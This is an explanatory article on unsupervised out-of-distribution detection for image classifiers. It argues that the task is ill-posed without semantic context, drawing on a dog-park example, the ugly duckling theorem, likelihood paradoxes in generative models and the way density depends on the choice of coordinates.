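# Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection: why it is ill-posed without semantic context, and what kinds of context make it tractable

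## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and what changes when there are no labels?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food-photo classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labelling it as a dish. In a self-driving car, a detector should raise a warning and hand control to the driver. The term dates from about 2017, but the problem is much older. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century.

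A classifier needs such a guard because it has no output for "none of these". Its last layer produces one raw score for each class in the training data, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax also exponentiates the raw scores, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between them, and a modest difference can produce a lopsided result. With two classes, cat and dog, a lead of 3 for cat gives cat a probability of 95%, whether the raw scores are 4 and 1 or −6 and −9. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aeroplane can produce that lead if it happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs. Training on cats and dogs does not require a network to learn what distinguishes both from aircraft.

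Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the winning digit received an average probability of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor makes the top probability approach 100%. Once the factor is large enough, the network behaves as a single linear function, so the gaps between raw scores keep growing with the factor. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Many systems accept confident predictions automatically and abstain only on doubtful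 ones, and Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, warn that confident errors therefore go unnoticed.

A detector adds two things to the classifier: an OOD score, which is a single number for each input, and a threshold. If a higher score means a more abnormal input, the whole rule is

flag x if s(x) > τ,

where s(x) is the score of input x and τ the threshold. (Many papers flip the sign, so that low scores are the suspicious ones.) A common choice of τ lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which means accepting a false alarm on one normal input in twenty. The detector does not check whether the classifier has confused two classes from the training data. That is a separate task, failure prediction, and Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give it a score and threshold of its own: first decide whether the input belongs, then whether to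 trust the label.

### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest OOD score uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed subtracting the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the winning class, from one. This can work even though the classifier gave random noise 91% confidence, because a detector only needs abnormal inputs to get *less* confidence than normal ones. They usually did. For a randomly chosen digit and noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. However, the score misses OOD inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes, and found that scores of this type let through over 60% of OOD images on average at the 95% threshold. The scores can also flag normal images. When a photograph contains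 two familiar objects, the classifier splits the probability between two classes, which raises the OOD score even though such photographs are ordinary training material.

Density methods ignore the classes and model the images themselves. They estimate a probability density p(x) from the training data and flag inputs where it is low, usually using −log p(x) as the score. Ruff and colleagues formally define anomalies as the points with p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. Classic estimators fit a bell curve to the data or sum small bumps placed on every training point, but they work poorly in the thousands of dimensions of an image. Deep-learning versions include the normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one and lets the likelihood be calculated exactly. Such models sometimes assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution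 images than to in-distribution ones, a fault that has its own literature.

Reconstruction methods assume that a network will poorly reconstruct anything unlike its training data. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. If it is trained only on intact carpet, it should rebuild intact carpet well and a cut in the weave badly. The score is the reconstruction error, for instance the sum of squared differences between the pixels of the original and the copy. An autoencoder general enough to rebuild anything would give no signal, because it would rebuild the cut as well as the intact carpet. According to Yang and colleagues, pixel-by-pixel reconstruction is not especially popular in OOD detection, partly because training takes a lot of computation. Newer variants rebuild the network's internal features instead, or hide part of the image and measure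 how well the network fills it in.

Distance methods work in a feature space. The later layers of a neural network represent each image as a vector, 768 numbers long in one model that Shin and Kim examine, and an image whose vector lies far from the training vectors is suspect. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance does not:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the feature vector of the new image, μ the mean of the training vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A departure of 5 from the mean adds 0.25 to D² along the first and 25 along the second, so the same step counts a hundred times more where the training data hardly vary. With class labels, the usual version computes a mean for each class and takes the distance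 to the nearest. An alternative measures the distance to the k-th closest training image and makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. Either way the score inherits the features: a difference that the network does not encode adds nothing to the distance.

### Judging a score

Since the threshold depends on the application, researchers mostly judge detectors by how well they rank inputs by abnormality. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more abnormal than a random in-distribution one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Another measure is average precision, which papers often report as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). For each OOD input, researchers compute the fraction of inputs ranked at or above it that are OOD, then average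 these fractions.

The two can differ on which detector is better. For example, two detectors might rank the same 20 images, 2 of them abnormal, in different orders. These images form 2 × 18 = 36 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image.

| Detector | Ranks of the abnormal images | Pairs in the wrong order | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 28/36 = 77.8% | (1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 60.0% |
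| B | 4 and 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 30/36 = 83.3% | (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 32.5% |

B has the higher AUROC, but A has much higher average precision. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved why in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, here 1/36 or 2.8 points, but raises average precision more near the top. Moving B's first abnormal image from fourth place to third adds 4.2 points of average precision, while moving A's second one from tenth to ninth adds 1.1.

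Detector A is better for an inspector with time for only one image, since it ranks a defect first and B does not, but B is better for an inspector who must find both defects, since that takes five images instead of ten. For this reason, McDermott and colleagues reject the widespread belief that average precision is the better measure whenever abnormal cases are rare. Average precision is also harder to compare across tests, because guessing scores roughly the share of abnormal inputs. That is about 10% in a large test with this mix, but in a list of only twenty, chance raises the average score for guessing to about 22%. AUROC and average precision can differ widely on real data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to find the digits that their network had misread, which made up 1.7% of the test set, AUROC was 97% and average precision was 48%.

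### Different in what way?

Images can differ from the training data in what they show or in how they show it. A semantic shift changes what the task is about, typically by introducing a class that was absent from training. A non-semantic shift, or covariate shift, changes something the task should ignore, such as the lighting, camera or drawing style. If x is the image and y is its label, a non-semantic shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x), while under a semantic shift the test and training labels do not overlap. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) tested the two shifts separately and together on DomainNet, a collection that covers the same classes in several styles. It used photographs of half the classes as in-distribution data. Photographs of the other half differed semantically, sketches of the first half differed non-semantically, and sketches of the other half differed in both ways. The semantic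 shift alone was the hardest to detect.

Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift and to make the classifier robust to other kinds of shift. A network that recognises dogs in photographs should preferably recognise them in fog too. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as an exception, since a cautious hospital may want the system to refuse any scan that departs from its training conditions. Definitions of OOD can disagree even in a simple case. If the training set contains some breeds of dog and a test image shows another, the image is in-distribution under a definition based on labels, because "dog" is a training label. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the missing breeds as OOD when they look very different. Choosing between these definitions requires a decision about the classifier's purpose, which can't be read from the photograph. That decision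 is one form of what later sections call context.

"Near" and "far" OOD describe how close the OOD inputs are to the training data, but usage of these terms also varies. In the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only semantically, while far-OOD sets also have an obviously different style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the near sets are other collections of small photographs, and the far sets include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses distance in feature space instead. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's classes are too varied for a neat semantic split, so the division follows how hard the images are to detect. Under this last usage, near OOD is difficult by definition.

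Many authors use "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the differences with a training set of cats. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A cat of a rare breed, such as the LaPerm, is an outlier because it is an improbable member of the training distribution. A cat of a newly created breed is a novelty because it reflects a change in the distribution. They then drop the distinction because the detection methods are essentially the same. The remaining difference is mostly in purpose, since people remove outliers as noise, investigate anomalies as faults or fraud, and keep novelties to learn from them.

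### Working without labels

"Supervised" has two meanings in this field. In anomaly detection it usually means that the training data include examples marked as abnormal, which is how Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use it. In OOD detection the labels are more often the class names of the normal images: this one a cat, that one a truck. An unsupervised detector in the strict sense has neither. It starts from a pile of in-distribution images, with no names attached and no indication of the task they serve. (Somebody still has to vouch for the pile. If undetected anomalies have slipped into it, the detector will learn them as normal.)

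Losing the labels affects the four kinds of score differently. Density and reconstruction scores stay the same, since they never used labels. Classifier confidence is unavailable, because there are no labels to train a classifier. Distance scores can still be computed, but the feature space has to be learned another way, usually by training on a surrogate task whose answers come from the images, such as predicting a picture's rotation. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe a typical approach. It uses the SimCLR method to train a network to match two altered copies of the same image, then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the training features to those of each new image.

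Working without labels has practical advantages. Labelling costs money, and in medicine or industry it often requires an expert. Methods that don't need labels can train on much larger collections, and Yang, Yu and Desell note that some of them beat a simple supervised baseline on common tests. These methods also suit cases where the task isn't fixed yet, as when an organisation wants to screen a stream of images before deciding what to classify. In fault-finding, the most important labels, those for faults, are scarce. A well-run factory produces few broken parts, and the next part to break may not resemble those on record, so learning from normal data alone is, according to Ruff and colleagues, the predominant approach to anomaly detection.

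Besides training the classifier, the labels define what counts as OOD. An image is OOD if its true label is not among the training labels, regardless of the background or lighting. Without labels, the detector has only the images to go by, and in raw pixels a white cat can be closer to a white dog than to a black cat.

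## Why can unlabelled images not show which differences matter?

A photograph of a dog also records the ground, the weather, and the effects of the lens and file compression. Any of these can change between training and use, but each user cares about only a few of them. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019; published at AAAI 2020) criticises OOD detection on this basis.

An image contains thousands of pixel values, but a task usually depends on only a few properties of the image. Most of the ways a new image can differ from the training set therefore don't matter to the task, and which ones do depends on what the system is for. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle of it. The picture is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects, which should still identify the bed despite its odd surroundings.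 They add that wanting the object recogniser to be less sure about a bed in a kitchen means wanting a biased model that relies on the surroundings to identify the object.

A detector with no information about the task has no basis for deciding whether to flag the kitchen. Ahmed and Courville apply this point particularly to density models, which researchers usually present as independent of any later use. They conclude that OOD detection without context is "too broad to be meaningful". They reserve the term "anomaly detection" for the narrower problem of finding semantic shift in a specified context, which is the problem their benchmarks and experiments address. They also recommend that systems tolerate all non-semantic shift, including camera and compression artefacts, but their argument about context does not depend on this recommendation.

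### Brown dogs on grass

Suppose a camera at a dog park has stored 10,000 photographs of brown dogs on grass. Two employees, a gatekeeper and a groundskeeper, each train an unsupervised detector on these photographs with the same software. The gatekeeper wants an alarm when the animal is not a dog, while the groundskeeper wants one when the ground is no longer grass.

| New photograph | Gatekeeper wants | Groundskeeper wants |
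|---|---|---|
| Brown cat on grass | Flag | Accept |
| Brown dog on snow | Accept | Flag |

Both detectors learned from the same images by the same procedure, so they give the same scores, apart from random variation in training. The gatekeeper needs the cat to score higher than the dog on snow, and the groundskeeper needs the reverse. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change which image scores higher.

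The conflict also limits AUROC. If a test consists of many photographs of each new kind, the gatekeeper's AUROC is the chance that a random cat photograph outscores a random snow photograph, and the groundskeeper's is the chance of the opposite. These add up to 100% (a tie counts as half for each), so a detector that achieves 90% for one user achieves 10% for the other. Every detector therefore averages 50% over the two users, the same as guessing. A more typical test would also include ordinary photographs of dogs on grass, which both users want to accept. If these make up half of the normal images for each user, the highest possible average is 75%, which a detector reaches if it scores all of them below the cat and snow photographs.

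Unsupervised OOD detection is ill-posed because it has no unique solution. Mathematicians call a problem well-posed when it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data alter it only slightly. The equation x + y = 10 fails the uniqueness condition in the same way, because it does not determine x. In the park's folder, the species, the coat colour and the ground never vary. A user might care about any combination of the three, which gives 2³ = 8 possible rules, including one that ignores all three. All eight rules accept every photograph in the folder and disagree only about photographs outside it.

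Ten times as many photographs of brown dogs on grass would still be consistent with all eight rules. Adding dogs on snow and sand would help more, because whoever vouches for that folder has accepted those backgrounds. The extra photographs are informative because someone selected them for a purpose, and the groundskeeper would have selected different ones. They still don't show whether coat colour matters.

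A detector still produces scores when the problem is ill-posed, and the scores may happen to suit the user. Every detector's scores reflect one of the possible answers, often because of choices its designers made before they saw any data. Li and colleagues note that network architectures and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) aim to keep predictions constant under certain changes. For instance, someone who trains on randomly recoloured copies has decided that colour is a nuisance factor, and that decision is also context because it did not come from the images.

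### Flagging every difference

A cautious designer could avoid choosing which differences matter by flagging every departure from the training data, but this would cause false alarms. The gatekeeper and the groundskeeper would each get the alarm they need and one they don't. If Ahmed and Courville are right that most changes are irrelevant to any given task, there would be many more false alarms in practice.

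Taken literally, the policy would flag every new image. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. It cites a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of training images.

The designer therefore has to tolerate some amount of difference, but the images do not determine how much. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs stopped being in-distribution. They consider calling a set of images OOD when accuracy on it drops below a limit that the user chooses. The mildest brightening is then OOD under a limit of 85% but not under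 one of 75%. This definition is unambiguous once the user has chosen a limit, but it applies to sets of images, whereas a detector has to judge images one at a time.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate-shifted images count as OOD. Work following *Generalized ODIN* counts all of them as OOD, while *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) count them as in-distribution if their class is familiar. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes both conventions and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to covariate-shifted images under either.

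Existing detectors flag a lot of harmless variation even when users want to detect only new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set seven detection methods to reject 75% of the images from new classes. At that setting, all seven discarded significantly more of the classifier's correct answers on covariate-shifted images than on unshifted ones.

### Flagging what the classifier gets wrong

Another approach is to ignore where an image came from and check whether the deployed model classifies it correctly. Averly and Chao (2023) propose this in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* because they consider a blanket policy of accepting or rejecting all covariate-shifted images wasteful or risky. One of their tests used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in unfamiliar styles. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs passed. The comparison included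 CLIP models, which were trained on a large, varied collection of captioned images.

| Classifier | Restyled images classified correctly | Restyled images that passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% |

ResNet50 misclassified almost two thirds of the restyled images, while the strongest CLIP model classified 88% of them correctly. Accepting them all would therefore let through ResNet50's errors, and rejecting them all would discard the CLIP model's correct answers. Confidence was also a poor way to detect the change of style. The CLIP models were more accurate than ResNet50 on restyled images and accepted more of them, and the strongest accepted them slightly more often than ordinary photographs.

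Guérin and colleagues had already given the idea a formal definition. The scope of a model f is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true label of image x. They call the task of flagging everything outside this set out-of-model-scope detection, and Averly and Chao's definition is the same in substance. It accommodates the rival conventions as extreme cases. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images is correct if the classifier fails on every one of them, and accepting them all is correct if it never fails.

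Guérin and colleagues tested how far detecting OOD images differs from detecting a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true origin of every image, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught in 54 tests, which combined 27 OOD sets with two networks. In 18 of these tests, the OOD images showed new classes, so the classifier could not be right and every alarm was justified. But in at least half of the 18, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors because it accepted familiar images that the network had misclassified. When the OOD images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

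The distinction also affects how to build a detector. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These 127 images are in-distribution but outside the model's scope. Guérin and colleagues left such images out when fitting a simple monitor that draws a box around normal feature vectors. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. This small gain was consistent across their tests.

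The model-specific definition seems clearly better for evaluating a detector that guards a classifier, since it gives a definite answer for every labelled test image. It doesn't solve the problem for unlabelled images, because it requires a model with a task and true labels for that task. Guérin and colleagues call their setting unsupervised, but they mean that the monitor sees no examples of unsafe inputs.

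In the dog park example, suppose that the gatekeeper's model labels every photograph "dog" and the groundskeeper's labels every photograph "grass". The gatekeeper's model is wrong about the cat and right about the dog on snow, and the reverse is true of the groundskeeper's. Under the definition, both employees now get the alarms they want, because the gatekeeper supplied an Ω that maps photographs to species and the groundskeeper supplied one that maps them to types of ground.

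*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that each model has its own criteria for rejecting images, which may vary widely even on the same dataset. Replacing the classifier therefore also changes what counts as abnormal. That is reasonable when the aim is to catch the classifier's errors, but awkward when the aim is to detect whether conditions have changed.

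Lucky guesses are also a difficulty. If the gatekeeper's model labels every image "dog", a photograph of a dog taken in total darkness falls within the model's scope because the label happens to be correct.

Work on camera-guided aircraft landing has since modified the definition. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the scope as the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate or safe. This suits systems that output a number, since the number will rarely match the truth exactly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its output stage relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the model's confidence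 is high. That would cover the case of the dog in the dark. But someone still has to decide what accuracy is acceptable, or which features are meaningful for landing an aircraft.

### Narrower terms

The trouble may lie in the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) itself. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the standard definition, which counts any difference in distribution as OOD. They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data, from transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and offer a template for researchers to state which kind of shift their work covers.

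A vocabulary that distinguishes "new species" from "new ground" helps readers of research papers tell whether two results concern the same problem, and it lets each employee state a request precisely. It helps the detector at the dog park less, because the photographs do not contain the request.

### When the camera fails

Ahmed and Courville's advice to tolerate non-semantic shift is hard to apply when an image is too degraded for the task. Suppose condensation blurs the lens until nobody could tell a dog from a cat. The animal in front of the camera is still a dog, so there has been no semantic shift, yet the system ought to raise an alarm. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts form a continuum, from benign corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. It treats some of these shifts as OOD for that reason, while acknowledging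 that the boundary "is not universally defined". Guérin and colleagues similarly question whether one of their most heavily brightened photographs still shows a dog.

The objection succeeds against the advice to tolerate every non-semantic shift, but it doesn't weaken the argument for context, and arguably it means that more context is needed. Blur that hides the difference between two breeds of hound may still leave a dog easy to tell from a lorry, so how much blur is too much depends on the task. The user therefore has to specify both the relevant factors and how much change in the other factors is acceptable for the task. A technician who maintains the camera needs the detector to look for blur itself. Ahmed and Courville's definition allows for this, because they call a factor semantic only relative to a context.

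### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe, a pioneer of pattern recognition, proved that every pair of distinguishable things shares the same number of properties, if every property that things can have is counted. This count doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, but it can't identify the odd one out. Watanabe named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Ugly Duckling", because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

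The dog park example is enough to show why. Suppose the photographs differ in two yes-or-no features, the animal (dog or cat) and the ground (grass or snow), which gives four kinds of photograph. A predicate is any rule that each kind either satisfies or does not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. They include "is a dog", but also "is a dog or on grass" and "is a dog on grass or a cat on snow".

Any two of the four kinds share exactly four predicates. A predicate that is true of both can be either true or false of each of the other two kinds, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities.

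| Compared with a dog on grass | Predicates that both satisfy |
|---|---|
| Dog on snow | dog; dog or on grass; dog or on snow; anything |
| Cat on grass | on grass; dog or on grass; cat or on grass; anything |
| Cat on snow | dog on grass or cat on snow; dog or on snow; cat or on grass; anything |

The cat on snow differs from the dog on grass in both features, but it shares four predicates with the dog on grass, as many as each of the other two kinds does. In general, n kinds give 2ⁿ predicates, and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. These numbers grow fast, as the pattern-recognition site 37steps points out. With k binary features there are 2ᵏ kinds of object, so three features already give 8 kinds and 256 predicates, with each pair of kinds sharing 64.

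*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) gives a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and another puzzle, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" emeralds. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for the rest. Likewise, every photograph in the park's folder fits both "dog" and "on grass".

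An obvious objection is that nobody would count "is a dog on grass or a cat on snow" as a real property. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several ways of shortening the list of properties. Blumson measures resemblance as the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has. In the example, this is 4/12, or one third, for every pair. Dropping predicates that nothing satisfies leaves it at one third. Keeping only the most specific predicates, one for each kind, makes it zero for every pair, because different kinds then share nothing. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

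Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman thought that importance was subjective, in which case the weights have to come from a user. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, in which case the weights could in principle be found without asking anybody. Objective weights would presumably rule out "is a dog on grass or a cat on snow", but "is a dog" and "is on grass" are both ordinary properties, and the two employees differ over which to monitor.

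Suppose only four predicates count, "dog", "cat", "on grass" and "on snow", and all have equal weight. By Blumson's measure, a cat on snow now has a resemblance of 0 to a dog on grass, so there is an ugly duckling. The cat on grass and the dog on snow, the two photographs about which the gatekeeper and the groundskeeper disagree, both have a resemblance of one third. Giving all the weight to the animal raises the dog on snow to 1 and lowers the cat on grass to 0, as the gatekeeper would like, while giving it all to the ground does the opposite.

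Real detectors measure distances, likelihoods or reconstruction errors instead of counting predicates, so the theorem does not prove that any particular detector will fail. Each of these measures has built-in weights that make some differences larger than others. Distance between raw pixels, for example, gives a lot of weight to colour.

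## Would a perfect model of the training images settle the question?

A designer could avoid asking users what matters by defining "out-of-distribution" as "improbable". Christopher Bishop described this approach in 1994, and density methods still use it, flagging images with low density p(x). The rule doesn't depend on the task, so it gives the gatekeeper and the groundskeeper the same answer. Any remaining mistakes would presumably come from a poor estimate of p, which a better model would fix.

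### House numbers that outscore the training images

Current estimates can be very poor. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained it on clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST). The results below are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

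| Training images | Unseen images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned the foreign images a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The density of an average house-number image is therefore roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags low-density images does worse than guessing on such pairs of datasets.

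Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result in two kinds of density model other than Glow, and also when they trained Glow on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods of all. However, the effect occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

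Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers (SVHN) have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. If a model uses a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each pixel value, its log-density falls by x²/2 at a distance x from the mean. Other data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 then score (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 higher per pixel value, on average, than the training data, because they cluster closer to the peak. As this account predicts, turning images greyer raised their likelihood. However, the derivation is an approximation and covers only flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere.

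Another explanation is that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in almost any photograph, and more so in a smooth one. The figures for Glow fit this explanation well. On house numbers, a version trained on them scored 2.057 bits per pixel value, and the version trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389. Never having seen a house number therefore worsened the score by only 0.33 bits, much less than the advantage house numbers get from being simple images.

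Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, use a formula that separates these two effects. If q is the distribution of some set of images and p_θ is the model, then

average of log p_θ(x) = −KL(q‖p_θ) − H(q).

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the images, and the entropy H(q) measures how varied they are. Foreign images always incur some penalty for poor fit, but lower variety can offset it. Li, Wang and colleagues still describe the ultimate cause of the paradox as unresolved.

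### Would the true distribution prefer house numbers too?

Researchers disagree about whether the high likelihoods are a mistake. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a model's typical samples need not lie where its density is highest. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, though its probability is only about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence with exactly 75 heads is about 850 billion times less probable, but there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such sequences, so together they have a probability of 9%.

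Images of house numbers might be like the run of 100 heads. Each could have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, but together they could have so little probability that nobody ever draws one. In that case a detector should use a typicality test, which flags images whose log-likelihood is unusually far from the training average in either direction.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this account. They point out that many other sets of sequences are as small and as probable as the typical set. If we swap one sequence with 75 heads out of the coin's typical set and the run of 100 heads in, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable, so size and probability give no reason to treat 100 heads as the abnormal sequence. They also find it implausible that the true CIFAR-10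 distribution contains any house numbers, although they concede that nobody can test this.

Their own explanation is estimation error, and a very small error is enough. For example, a model of a million equally likely training images might wrongly give 1% of the total probability to 10,000 foreign images that never occur, split equally among them. Each foreign image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each training image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every foreign image ranks above every training image. Yet the average log-likelihood of the training images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of the images the model generates are still training images. With only 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to rank them higher.

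A perfect model might still work, but ordinary progress in image modelling may not help much, because likelihood on ordinary test images is barely affected by the error that matters for detection. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, improved detection on the difficult pairs but made the likelihoods worse.

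Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also blame the estimates, and propose measuring how much several models' likelihoods for an image differ. They compute each model's share w of the total likelihood, then take 1/Σw². With five models, the score is 5 if all give the image the same likelihood and close to 1 if one model's likelihood is much larger than the others'. A low score suggests that the image is OOD. The method detects a lack of evidence about the image, and it depends on the models being imperfect, because five perfect models would all give an image the same likelihood and every image would score 5.

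### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Suppose the estimate is exact. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that low density still doesn't identify anomalies, because density is probability per unit of volume and the volume depends on how the data are written down. In one dimension, if an invertible function f gives each point x a new coordinate f(x), the density there becomes

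p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Stretching the axis around a point lowers the density there, and squeezing the axis raises it. Neither change loses information, because the original coordinates can be recovered from the new ones.

The standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, has density 0.399 at 0 and 0.004 at 3, so 3 looks like the anomaly. If we replace x with the cumulative distribution function Φ(x), the share of the distribution below x, then 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. This change of variables divides the density p(x) by the slope of Φ, which is also p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. A different change of variables reverses the original order.

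| Coordinate | Density at the original point 0 | Density at the original point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.399 | 0.004 |
| Φ(x) | 1 | 1 |
| x stretched 90-fold around 0 and squeezed 90-fold around 3 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any strictly positive distribution, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates makes the density at each point equal to the score. An adversary could therefore produce almost any ranking without changing the model. A typicality test also fails in coordinates where the density is 1 everywhere, because every point has the average log-density.

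Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't settle which points are unusual either. Many models do this by mapping images to a standard normal distribution in many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, twisting the space locally can exchange the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The usual coordinates for storing photographs are also a choice, even though nobody designed them to fool a detector. Suppose the light reaching a pixel is equally likely to have any intensity from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store roughly the square root of the intensity, so the stored value y has density 2y. An intensity of 0.04 becomes 0.2, with a density of 0.4, while an intensity of 0.81 becomes 0.9, with a density of 1.8. The dark value now looks less normal than the bright one only because of the file format.

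Le Lan and Dinh construct an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The range of whites is a thousand times smaller than the range of blacks, so the two have the same probability density. A few pixels are a particular dark grey, where the density is ten times lower. A perfect density model flags the dark grey pixels, which a person can hardly tell from black, and accepts the white ones.

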